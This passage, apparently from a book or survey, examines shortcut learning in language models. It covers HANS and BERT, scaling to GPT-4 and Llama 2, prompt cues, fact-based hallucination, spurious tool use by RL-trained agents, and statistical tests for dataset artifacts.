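D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds of data. The training data and the loss do not determine which of these models the procedure returns, so the result depends on details like the random seed. The 100 BERT models are an unusually clear example of underspecification.

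Underspecification differs from a case where the shortcut raises held-out accuracy. The header words raised it for the newsgroup classifier, so choosing the version trained without many of the suspect words meant accepting a lower held-out score. The better BERT runs were no less accurate on held-out data, and a researcher could pick them out by also testing them on HANS. But this works only if someone has already thought of the right test and at least one run does well on it, and no run did well on passive sentences.

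On Camburu's account, models learn shortcuts because these help them predict the labels. This explains the header words more easily than it does the BERT runs, and it does not explain why a model would rely on a clue when another feature of the input predicts the labels better.

### Why training takes the shortcut first

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and give a classifier two features. The shortcut feature has size 5 and the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. In the remaining 10%, the exceptions, it has the opposite sign. The reliable feature has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The classifier is a logistic regression:

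score = *w*₁ × (shortcut feature) + *w*₂ × (reliable feature)

The model outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example with label *y* is *m* = *y* × score, which is positive when the output is correct. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−*m*)).

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight increases. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier at first gives each label a probability of ½. At that point, the average slope for a weight is ½ times the average of *y* × feature:

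shortcut: ½ × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.0

reliable: ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5

The shortcut's weight therefore grows four times as fast, even though the other feature is the better predictor. With a step size of 0.1, the weights after one step are 0.2 and 0.05. An ordinary example has a margin of 5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.05, and an exception has a margin of −5 × 0.2 + 0.05 = −0.95, so the classifier gets every exception wrong. A different step size would multiply both margins by the same positive number, so the classifier would still get every exception wrong.

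The result depends on the size of the features. If both had size 1, the slopes would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the classifier would get everything right after one step. In a neural network, "size" corresponds roughly to how strongly a feature shows up in the numbers the network computes from the text. An exclamation mark or a repeated word probably shows up more strongly than who did what to whom, but this is a guess that the example doesn't prove.

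In this two-feature case, the shortcut's lead is temporary. Ordinary examples soon have a low loss, so the exceptions have more and more influence on the average. The shortcut's weight peaks at about 0.40 after a dozen steps and then slowly falls, while the reliable feature's weight keeps rising. After about 100 steps, *w*₂ is more than five times *w*₁, so the exceptions have a positive margin and the classifier gets every example right from then on. Stopping training earlier would leave a classifier with 90% accuracy that relied on the shortcut.

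### When a model memorizes the exceptions

The model eventually relies on the reliable feature because nothing else in this set-up lets it classify the exceptions correctly. Real inputs contain many other features that could. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, used the same set-up with a shortcut feature of size 10 and added 298 features of random noise. In language data, the noise would be names, rare words and other details that happen to occur in a particular text and are unrelated to its label.

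A linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples, including about 100 exceptions in which a shortcut feature disagreed with the label. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data, with a loss of around one billionth. On new data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right. It was about 90% accurate on new examples where the shortcut held and about 30% accurate on new exceptions, so it would score about 84% on fresh examples from the original source. It had classified the training exceptions correctly by using their noise, which didn't help with exceptions it had not seen.

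Training would end there because of what gradient descent does after a classifier gets every training example right. Multiplying all the weights by the same number above 1 then lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions matter. Puli and colleagues rely on earlier mathematical work showing that these proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

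Suppose there is only one exception. Using only the reliable feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut feature has size 10, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01. This gives ordinary examples a margin of 1 but leaves the exception at −1. To raise the exception's margin to 1, the classifier can put a tiny weight on each of the 298 noise features, matched to the noise in that example. Their contributions add up to the required 2, while the squares of their weights add up to only about 4/298, or 0.013. The total sum of squares is then about 0.02, compared with 1 for the reliable rule. The noise weights barely affect other examples because the noise in those examples is unrelated, so the contributions mostly cancel out.

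Each further exception needs its own adjustment, so memorizing takes the least adjustment when there are few exceptions compared with noise features. Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this: if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise features and the shortcut feature is large enough, the max-margin classifier almost certainly depends more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature. Their experiment had about 100 exceptions, so the calculation favors the shortcut less strongly there, but the shortcut still dominated.

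The classifier behaved this way with 300 parameters and 1,000 training examples, although people often blame such behaviour on models having more parameters than examples. It needed only enough spare capacity to tell the exceptions apart. A further experiment tested the explanation by changing the loss so that increasing a margin beyond a certain size no longer lowered it. The same linear classifier then relied on the reliable feature and was almost always right on the new data.

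NLI is messier than this, since people sometimes disagree about the labels and no single feature of the input always gives the answer. Puli and colleagues did find the same dependence on the shortcut when they trained neural networks on their artificial data. Only 261 MultiNLI examples contradict the lexical overlap rule, so a network of BERT's size could memorize them or get them right with another shortcut, such as the one about negation. Neither the HANS results nor the 100 runs show whether BERT did either.

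### Does held-out accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Comparisons of many models show a closer link between held-out accuracy and accuracy on data from other sources than HANS and the distracting sentences might suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for many image classifiers, on tasks that included recognizing everyday objects, wild animals and land use in satellite images. The two accuracies were strongly correlated, and this held across model types, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) studied the same relationship for models trained on SQuAD.

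These comparisons mostly concern natural shifts, in which the new data come from another place, time or kind of text, and nobody has chosen examples to make a model fail. If the trend holds, a team that picks the model with the best held-out score will usually also have the best model for the new data. This supports using ordinary tests to rank models, but the held-out scores can still overstate how well the models do on new data. If every model lost 15 percentage points on the new data, the correlation would be perfect, but every held-out score would be 15 points too high.

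The trend is also compatible with failure on a challenge set, because most natural data contain few examples that break any particular shortcut. Suppose a share *r* of the new examples are exceptions, and let *A* be a model's accuracy on the other examples and *E* its accuracy on the exceptions. Then:

accuracy on the new data = (1 − *r*)*A* + *rE*

Among the 100 BERT runs, *E* ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical overlap examples. If 2% of the new data were like these, that 50-point difference would change overall accuracy by one percentage point, which would be hard to notice when comparing models whose scores range from 50% to 90%. In the non-entailment half of HANS, *r* is 100%.

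The range of models also matters, because correlations across many models come largely from the contrast between weak and strong ones, and the BERT runs all had nearly the same held-out accuracy. HANS scores show some sign of a trend across model types. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, does better than BERT on MultiNLI, and in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments it scored 74.5% on HANS overall, compared with BERT's 52.4%. But among the four models in the original HANS study, SPINN had the lowest score on MultiNLI and the highest on the subsequence examples.

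In a rough check on the sixteen question answering models, held-out performance was some guide to robustness but a poor way to choose between good models. Across the scores that Jia and Liang published, the correlation between ordinary F1 and F1 with distracting sentences is about 0.66. Without the weakest model, a simple logistic regression far behind the others, it drops to about 0.41. Two models with almost the same ordinary scores, 78.5 and 78.6, got 46.6 and 37.9 with the distracting sentences.

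Miller and colleagues also found that the trend is weak for a natural shift in a medical dataset of tissue images and for some artificial changes to photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the trend can reverse, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on the shifted data. Noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and shortcut features can contribute by masking the features that matter. The paper also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data, under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features.

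Of the two newsgroup classifiers, the one with lower held-out accuracy did better on web pages. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar reversal with BERT. One method of reducing its reliance on shortcuts lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.9 percentage points but raised its score on HANS by 11.4.

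## The view that larger models have outgrown the problem

Most of the failures in the previous section come from BERT, released in 2018, or from older models. The standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters, while PaLM, released by Google in 2022, has 540 billion. Users also no longer need to fine-tune a model for each task. They can describe the task in a prompt written in ordinary language, with or without a few worked examples. Reliance on shallow statistics may therefore be a weakness that larger models have outgrown.

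### Old failures and new models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, argued that researchers often treat the failures of old models as failures of current ones. He calls this underclaiming, and his main example is Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences. All the models in that test predate pretraining, but later papers kept citing the results as evidence about language models in general. For example, Linzen, one of the researchers behind HANS, cited them in 2020 to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

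Bowman collected the F1 scores of two pretrained models on the same test. The table adds the human scores that Jia and Liang reported.

| | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | One added sentence | Worst of several versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding one sentence lowered the score of ReasoNet, the best of the original models, by 31 points. Two years later, it lowered XLNet's score by 12. That is a large improvement, though people's scores fell by only about 3.

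Research on the weaknesses of language models often lags behind the newest models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Later models can perform much better. On a small test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. A reader therefore tends to compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of models about three years older. Developers have good reason to show that each new model repeats earlier successes, but nobody has the same incentive to check whether it still has the old weaknesses.

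Some test sets also exaggerate failure by design. If researchers keep only the examples that one model gets wrong, that model will score 0% however good it is, and similar models will also score badly. HANS is less open to this objection because McCoy and colleagues built it from sentence templates, without selecting BERT's mistakes. But they chose constructions where word overlap is misleading, so a low score on HANS doesn't measure how well a model does NLI in general. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was meant to trick it.

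He has practical reasons for this. A company that sees its system working well is unlikely to listen to researchers who insist the system understands nothing, even when they are right about other faults, such as racial bias. Society will also be badly prepared for powerful systems if experts keep playing down what current ones can do.

Bowman's argument limits what anyone can conclude from old results. It doesn't establish that newer models are free of shortcuts, which requires testing them.

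### Learning from a few exceptions

Pretraining could make a model less dependent on word overlap in two ways. The model might learn enough about sentence structure from general text that it never adopts this shortcut. Or it might still need to see exceptions to the shortcut during fine-tuning, but learn more from them than a network without pretraining would. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) presents strong evidence for the second.

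They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI with five random seeds and tested it on HANS, where always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, 340 million parameters | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% |

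RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT. More parameters and more text were both associated with better results on HANS, as one would expect if models outgrow the problem.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues looked for exceptions in the training data. They counted 727 MultiNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, perhaps because they matched words more strictly.) Tu and colleagues then removed more and more of the non-entailment pairs, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, and with 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop.

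Pretraining had therefore helped these models generalize from the training pairs that contradicted the shortcut, rather than teaching them not to rely on word overlap. However, 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than 727, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

Longer training mattered too. Tu and colleagues went through the data 20 times, whereas three or four passes are usually enough for MultiNLI. The smaller BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Similarly, the two-feature classifier got the exceptions right only late in training. BERT also kept improving on exceptions it had not trained on, so it did more than memorize individual pairs.

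The same models did much worse on PAWS, a challenge set for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Its pairs have nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data contained 247 exceptions to the rule that questions with the same words have the same meaning. The larger RoBERTa scored 39.5% on PAWS, slightly below the 40.6% for BERT without pretraining. PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. When the researchers trained the models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. So an improvement on HANS doesn't guarantee one on other challenge sets, even when the shortcut is similar.

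### Prompted models on HANS

Most people now use models much larger than RoBERTa and seldom fine-tune them. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such models on 3,000 pairs from MultiNLI and 3,000 from each of the three groups in HANS. Some prompts contained three solved examples from MultiNLI, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Each HANS cell below gives accuracy on non-entailment pairs first, then on entailment pairs.

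| Model and prompt | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0 / 96.7% | 73.5 / 95.8% | 80.0 / 96.7% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7 / 81.3% | 48.6 / 88.6% | 47.2 / 77.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54.3% | 42.2 / 99.0% | 6.0 / 99.7% | 0.8 / 95.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 57.7% | 40.7 / 66.9% | 53.8 / 61.6% | 34.9 / 77.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, three examples | 57.8% | 3.6 / 100.0% | 3.1 / 99.8% | 1.6 / 99.6% |
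| Llama 2, 70 billion, three examples and reasoning | 70.9% | 66.2 / 78.2% | 54.0 / 68.0% | 38.4 / 78.9% |

GPT-4's results are good evidence that a large model can avoid the simplest of these shortcuts. It got all the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap right, while the ordinary BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained in 2026 got 9.5% right. GPT-4 also did far better than BERT on the other two groups, but it still made many more mistakes on their non-entailment pairs than on their entailment pairs. It may therefore have kept some tendency to accept a hypothesis that repeats part of the premise.

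The smaller Llama 2 performed much like BERT on the subsequence and constituent groups in HANS. The larger one did so only when its prompt contained three examples from MultiNLI. Those examples hardly changed its accuracy on MultiNLI, but they made it answer "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS. Asking the model for its reasoning as well reversed much of this effect.

Interpreting such scores requires both halves of HANS. Mistral-7B, a small model, got 96.2% of the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap right without examples in its prompt, but only 53.9% of the entailment pairs. It was apparently biased against answering "entailment". ChatGLM3-6B scored 0% on every non-entailment group when its prompt contained examples. But it also scored only 35.6% on MultiNLI, about what a model would get by giving the same label every time, so its failure on HANS is weak evidence that it relies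 on word overlap.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning, but their results don't support a general rule that reliance on shortcuts increases with size. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2's non-entailment scores do get worse at each step from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples, though, the 70-billion-parameter version beats the 13-billion-parameter one on two of the three groups, and GPT-4 does best of all the models on all three when the entailment and non-entailment halves are both counted.

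GPT-4 did worse with other changes. The researchers added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With examples and reasoning in the prompt, it fell from 83.0% to 67.3%. Accuracy also fell to 67.4% when they repeatedly added phrases such as "and red is red" to other pairs, and to 70.0% when they rewrote the premises in the style of the Bible.

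The researchers meant the first test to reveal a shortcut from negation to "contradiction", like the one that hypothesis-only models learn. That shortcut may partly explain the mistakes. But the premise doesn't mention green or red, so a model could answer "neutral" because the hypothesis adds information that the premise doesn't support. A careful person might hesitate for the same reason. The Bible-style premises came from an automatic rewriting program, which may have changed some of their meanings. GPT-4 was certainly brittle in these tests, but that alone doesn't show what rule led to its mistakes.

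In one case, the stated reasoning contains the mistake. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers, Gemini-Pro wrote that the two sentences were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment".

Fine-tuned classifiers still had the problem in 2025. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the ordinary fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples. Half of the examples are not entailments, so the models' accuracy was at most 55.3%.

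Researchers still look for surface features that affect newer models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about correlations between sentence structure and subject area. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on NLI pairs that contain metaphors. They concluded that word overlap and sentence length affected the answers more than the metaphors did. Most of their data came from earlier projects that had made each hypothesis by replacing only the metaphorical word in the premise, so the two sentences were nearly the same.

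They also had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in entirely literal language. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, fell from 92.1% to 85.9%, when it should have risen if metaphor were the main difficulty. The new sentences probably overlapped less with their partners, which fits the researchers' conclusion, although the rewriting could also have changed some meanings.

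### Cues in a prompt

A model can also pick up a spurious correlation from the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed models four labeled reviews and asked them to label a fifth. In the prompt, they added a cue to the reviews with one of the labels, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added the same cue to test reviews with the opposite label, so a model that followed the cue would get them wrong.

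The table shows how many percentage points OPT, a family of models from Meta, lost on film reviews (SST2) and product reviews (CR).

| Parameters | SST2, word | SST2, sentence | CR, word | CR, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 5.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.8 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.5 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| 13 billion | 20.6 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Adding the cue only to the prompt, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by less than five points, so the cue did not simply make the reviews harder to understand. The models had connected it with a label after seeing it in a handful of examples. In another experiment with eight examples, putting the cue in just one of them caused a large drop in accuracy.

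Tang and colleagues report that larger models lose more accuracy. The largest OPT model did lose the most in three of the four columns above, but it lost the least on product reviews with the added sentence. They also compare two versions of GPT-2, but the smaller one scored about 50% on ordinary reviews, no better than guessing. It had learned almost nothing from the prompt, so the cue could hardly mislead it.

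The results are still a problem for the idea that scale alone removes shortcuts, because a model has to be able to learn from examples before it can learn the wrong thing from them. But when every positive review in a prompt ends with the same odd sentence, the four examples don't rule out that the sentence is part of the task. People ignore it because they have a firm idea of what reviews are for. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and none of the models had been further trained to follow instructions, which might have given them the same idea.

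### Answers from memory

Large models are trained on a great deal of text about the world, which gives them a source of wrong answers that small classifiers largely lacked. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models accept a hypothesis because they would label it true without the premise, even when the premise doesn't support it. The study used LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

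For instance, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows. They made this change throughout a test set and separately asked each model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses that it considered true and 18.8% of the rest. LLaMA and PaLM were also about twice as likely to give this answer when they considered the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did support their hypotheses by accident, too few to explain all of the apparent mistakes.

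Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true made little difference. The two figures fell to 39.0% and 17.6%.

The researchers then changed the names without changing the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is still valid if Helsinki replaces India and apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names but only 55.3% with random well-known names. Its "entailment" answers were correct slightly more often after the change, 68.8% of the time compared with 62.4%. Since half of the pairs in the test are entailments, it must have answered "entailment" for about 74% of the original pairs and 40% of the changed ones. The familiar facts seem to have made it more likely to answer "entailment" without making it better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones.

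The effect on measured performance can be very large. McKenna and colleagues divided the original test into pairs where a model's belief about the hypothesis pointed to the right label and pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, while PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. On RTE-1, an older and more varied NLI test, GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5 but PaLM only from 87.1 to 83.4, so the size of the effect depends on both the model and the data. An appendix also reports substantial drops for GPT-4.

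A second habit was to judge entailment by word frequency. General terms are usually more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "she sprints" entails "she runs". Guessing "entailment" whenever the premise uses the rarer expression will therefore often work, even though a word's frequency has no bearing on whether an inference is valid. With random premises and all names replaced by labels such as "location X", the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise used the rarer expression.

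LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so neither habit can come from fine-tuning on an NLI dataset. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes the artifacts that hypothesis-only models learned from labeled examples from the preference for known facts, which comes from pretraining. Better NLI data would not remove the cause of that preference, which also matters outside NLI. If an employee asks whether their company's rulebook allows something, a model with this habit may answer based on typical rulebooks instead.

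### Cues and contamination

A model may also do well on a test because the test questions were in its training data, which is called contamination. Unlike a shortcut, which also works on new examples from the same source, a memorized answer works only for the question it belongs to.

Suppose that a model has memorized a share *m* of the test questions and answers the others correctly with probability *a*. Then:

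test score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

If *m* is 20% and *a* is 70%, the model scores 76%. On new questions written the same way, it would score 70%. The classifier that relied on exclamation marks would still score 95% on new reviews from the same website. New questions from the same source can therefore reveal contamination but not a shortcut. Detecting a shortcut requires a challenge set, which can itself become contaminated once it is public.

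HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training, and memorization could have contributed to its perfect score on part of the set. But memorization should have helped about equally with all three groups, and GPT-4 correctly labeled only 73.5% of the non-entailment subsequence pairs. The knowledge that misled GPT-3.5 about George Bush differs from memorizing a test. The model had probably read the fact many times, but it didn't need to have seen the test question or its label.

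### Confident guesses

Developers try to stop models from stating false things by training them to admit when they don't know, or by discarding low-confidence answers. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method works well against mistakes caused by spurious correlations.

In one experiment, researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a name, a birthplace, an employer and other details, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. They varied how closely surnames were tied to these details by letting a person's surname determine a detail such as birthplace with probability ρ and choosing the detail at random otherwise. Several standard methods could detect when a model was making up an answer at ρ = 0, where surnames were unrelated to birthplaces, but most of these methods failed at ρ = 0.9.

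This is to be expected from training that rewards accuracy. At ρ = 0.9, guessing a birthplace from the surname will be right for at least nine in ten new people who follow the same pattern, so high confidence in the guess is reasonable as a matter of probability. But the model presents the guess as a known fact about the person, and gives no sign of doubt when it is wrong.

The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in their training data. The stronger the correlation, the less often the models did so, and the worse they recalled facts about people who were in the data. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

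Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for real training data, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When those things appeared together more often, the models' stated confidence was higher and their answers were more consistent across ten attempts. The researchers also tried other ways of detecting wrong answers from the two smaller models, and most worked barely better than chance in the group where the things named appeared together most often.

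For GPT-5, this is weaker evidence than the experiment with surnames. Two names that often appear together usually have a real connection, and a model should be more confident about well-documented subjects. The test of GPT-5 covered only its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers, and the results could come from either reliance on a spurious correlation or ordinary knowledge.

### Unnecessary searches

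Language models can also act as agents, which use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward for a correct final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent might learn to pick a tool for an irrelevant reason.

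The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. The researchers chose a different cue for each training run and added it to every factual question but to none of the mathematics problems. They then tested the agent on new mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows the results on two sets of problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K, with the cue first and without it second.

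| Cue | DeepMath, searched | DeepMath, correct | GSM8K, searched | GSM8K, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web index number | 22.6 / 2.7% | 53.4 / 54.0% | 40.1 / 0.9% | 83.0 / 84.4% |
| The tag "reference" | 9.5 / 1.8% | 56.4 / 57.8% | 21.3 / 1.2% | 86.4 / 89.2% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4 / 1.7% | 48.8 / 57.4% | 9.5 / 0.0% | 81.6 / 93.4% |

Searching the web does not help with these problems. Adding a cue changed the search rate by less than two percentage points for agents that had trained without it. The first cue made the agent search on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems but lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the agent could usually ignore what it found. A developer who checked only the final answers would probably miss the shortcut, which is a long-standing weakness of held-out accuracy.

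In the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training did not make the agent run much more code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent had not learned to do the mathematics. Its accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues that accompanied the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

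If the researchers are right, an agent becomes more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at a task. Tang and colleagues' smaller GPT-2 fits this idea, since it was too weak to be misled. But Yang and colleagues studied only one tool that the agent learned to use well and one that it did not, so some other difference between searching and programming could explain the result. The cues were also artificial and far more regular than most correlations in real data.

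### How current the evidence is

The delay that Bowman described persists. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) is mainly about models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as BERT, and not the largest models of its time, as its title might suggest. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, pass many standard tests of reasoning about what other people believe, but remain brittle when small details change.

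The evidence that word overlap almost completely misleads models comes from fine-tuned classifiers and from smaller or older open models. The direct evidence on cues in prompts covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 is the strongest model in the tests on HANS and on remembered facts, and it has since had several successors. Only the SimpleQA experiment includes GPT-5, which also has successors. Neither side therefore has a direct test of the newest models like the one HANS provided for BERT. Scale has clearly weakened some shortcuts, but the evidence from the agents shows that training for correct answers can still create new ones.

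### Datasets written by language models

Better models might also solve the problem by writing better training data than hurried online workers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI training premises. The researchers then trained a version of BERT on each set, showing it only the hypotheses.

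| Author of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 92.7% | 72% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4 wrote slightly better examples than people did, by the usual check on individual pairs, but its hypotheses as a set revealed far more about their labels. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. "Outdoors" appeared in 8,182 of its hypotheses, 97% of which were entailments.

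The models used much the same strategies for each label as the SNLI workers. They had not simply copied SNLI, since their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new ones written by people. GPT-4 had reproduced many of the workers' patterns and used them more consistently.

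## The view that data and training should be repaired

GPT-4 wrote NLI data with stronger artifacts than the data written by hurried online workers, so better writers alone don't solve the problem. Researchers can also debias a model, either by repairing the data after collecting them or by changing the training so that the model relies less on spurious correlations. Both approaches require researchers to decide first which correlations to remove, and they disagree about this.

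### A statistical test for artifacts

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest answer in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should make one label more likely than another. On this view, even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it and a competent reader never judges by that word alone. They accept that a system built only to label ordinary reviews accurately may as well use the word, but they want to test whether a machine understands how sentences express an opinion.

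They propose a simple test. Suppose a word occurs *n* times in a dataset, and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a particular label. Let *p*₀ be the share that chance would give, which is one third for three equally common labels. Then:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

The denominator is the typical size of a random deviation from *p*₀. If a word occurs 1,000 times and 90% of its occurrences are in contradictions, the numerator is 0.567 and the denominator is 0.0149, so *z* is about 38. Random variation would seldom produce a *z* above 2.

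A word with the same 90% share but only ten occurrences has a *z* of 3.8. A word that occurs 100,000 times and has one label in 36% of those cases has a *z* of about 18, although 36% is barely more than a third. PMI, which Gururangan and colleagues used, depends mainly on the share, so it would rank such a word near the bottom.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the test to the SNLI training data. These were among the highest values:

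| Feature | Associated label | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise | entailment | 140.16 |
| "for" | neutral | 93.86 |
| "to" | neutral | 83.30 |
| "sleeping" | contradiction | 80.68 |
| "outside" | entailment | 77.64 |
| "nobody" | contradiction | 68.44 |
| "no" | contradiction | 52.58 |
| "cat" | contradiction | 50.72 |

"For" and "to" probably rank so high because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose. A large *z* is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but even a weak correlation can produce one if the word is common enough, so their rank above "nobody" doesn't mean they predict the label better.

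Ross and colleagues counted 3,496 features with a *z* above 2. About one in 44 unrelated pairs of a word and a label would pass that threshold by chance, so some of these features are false alarms. Gardner and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, a *z* of about 5, to account for testing 28,000 different words. They still found far more suspect words in SNLI than earlier studies had.

Collecting more data in the same way makes the problem easier to detect but no smaller. For example, a word may appear equally often in positive and negative texts before the people building the dataset discard a share *r* of the negative ones that contain it. For every positive text with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 20%, that share is 55.6% however many texts they collect, but the *z*-score against an even split rises from only 1.1 with 100 occurrences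 to 11 with 10,000. Hiring more people helps if their habits differ, because the habits partly cancel out, but it does little about habits that come from instructions everyone has read.

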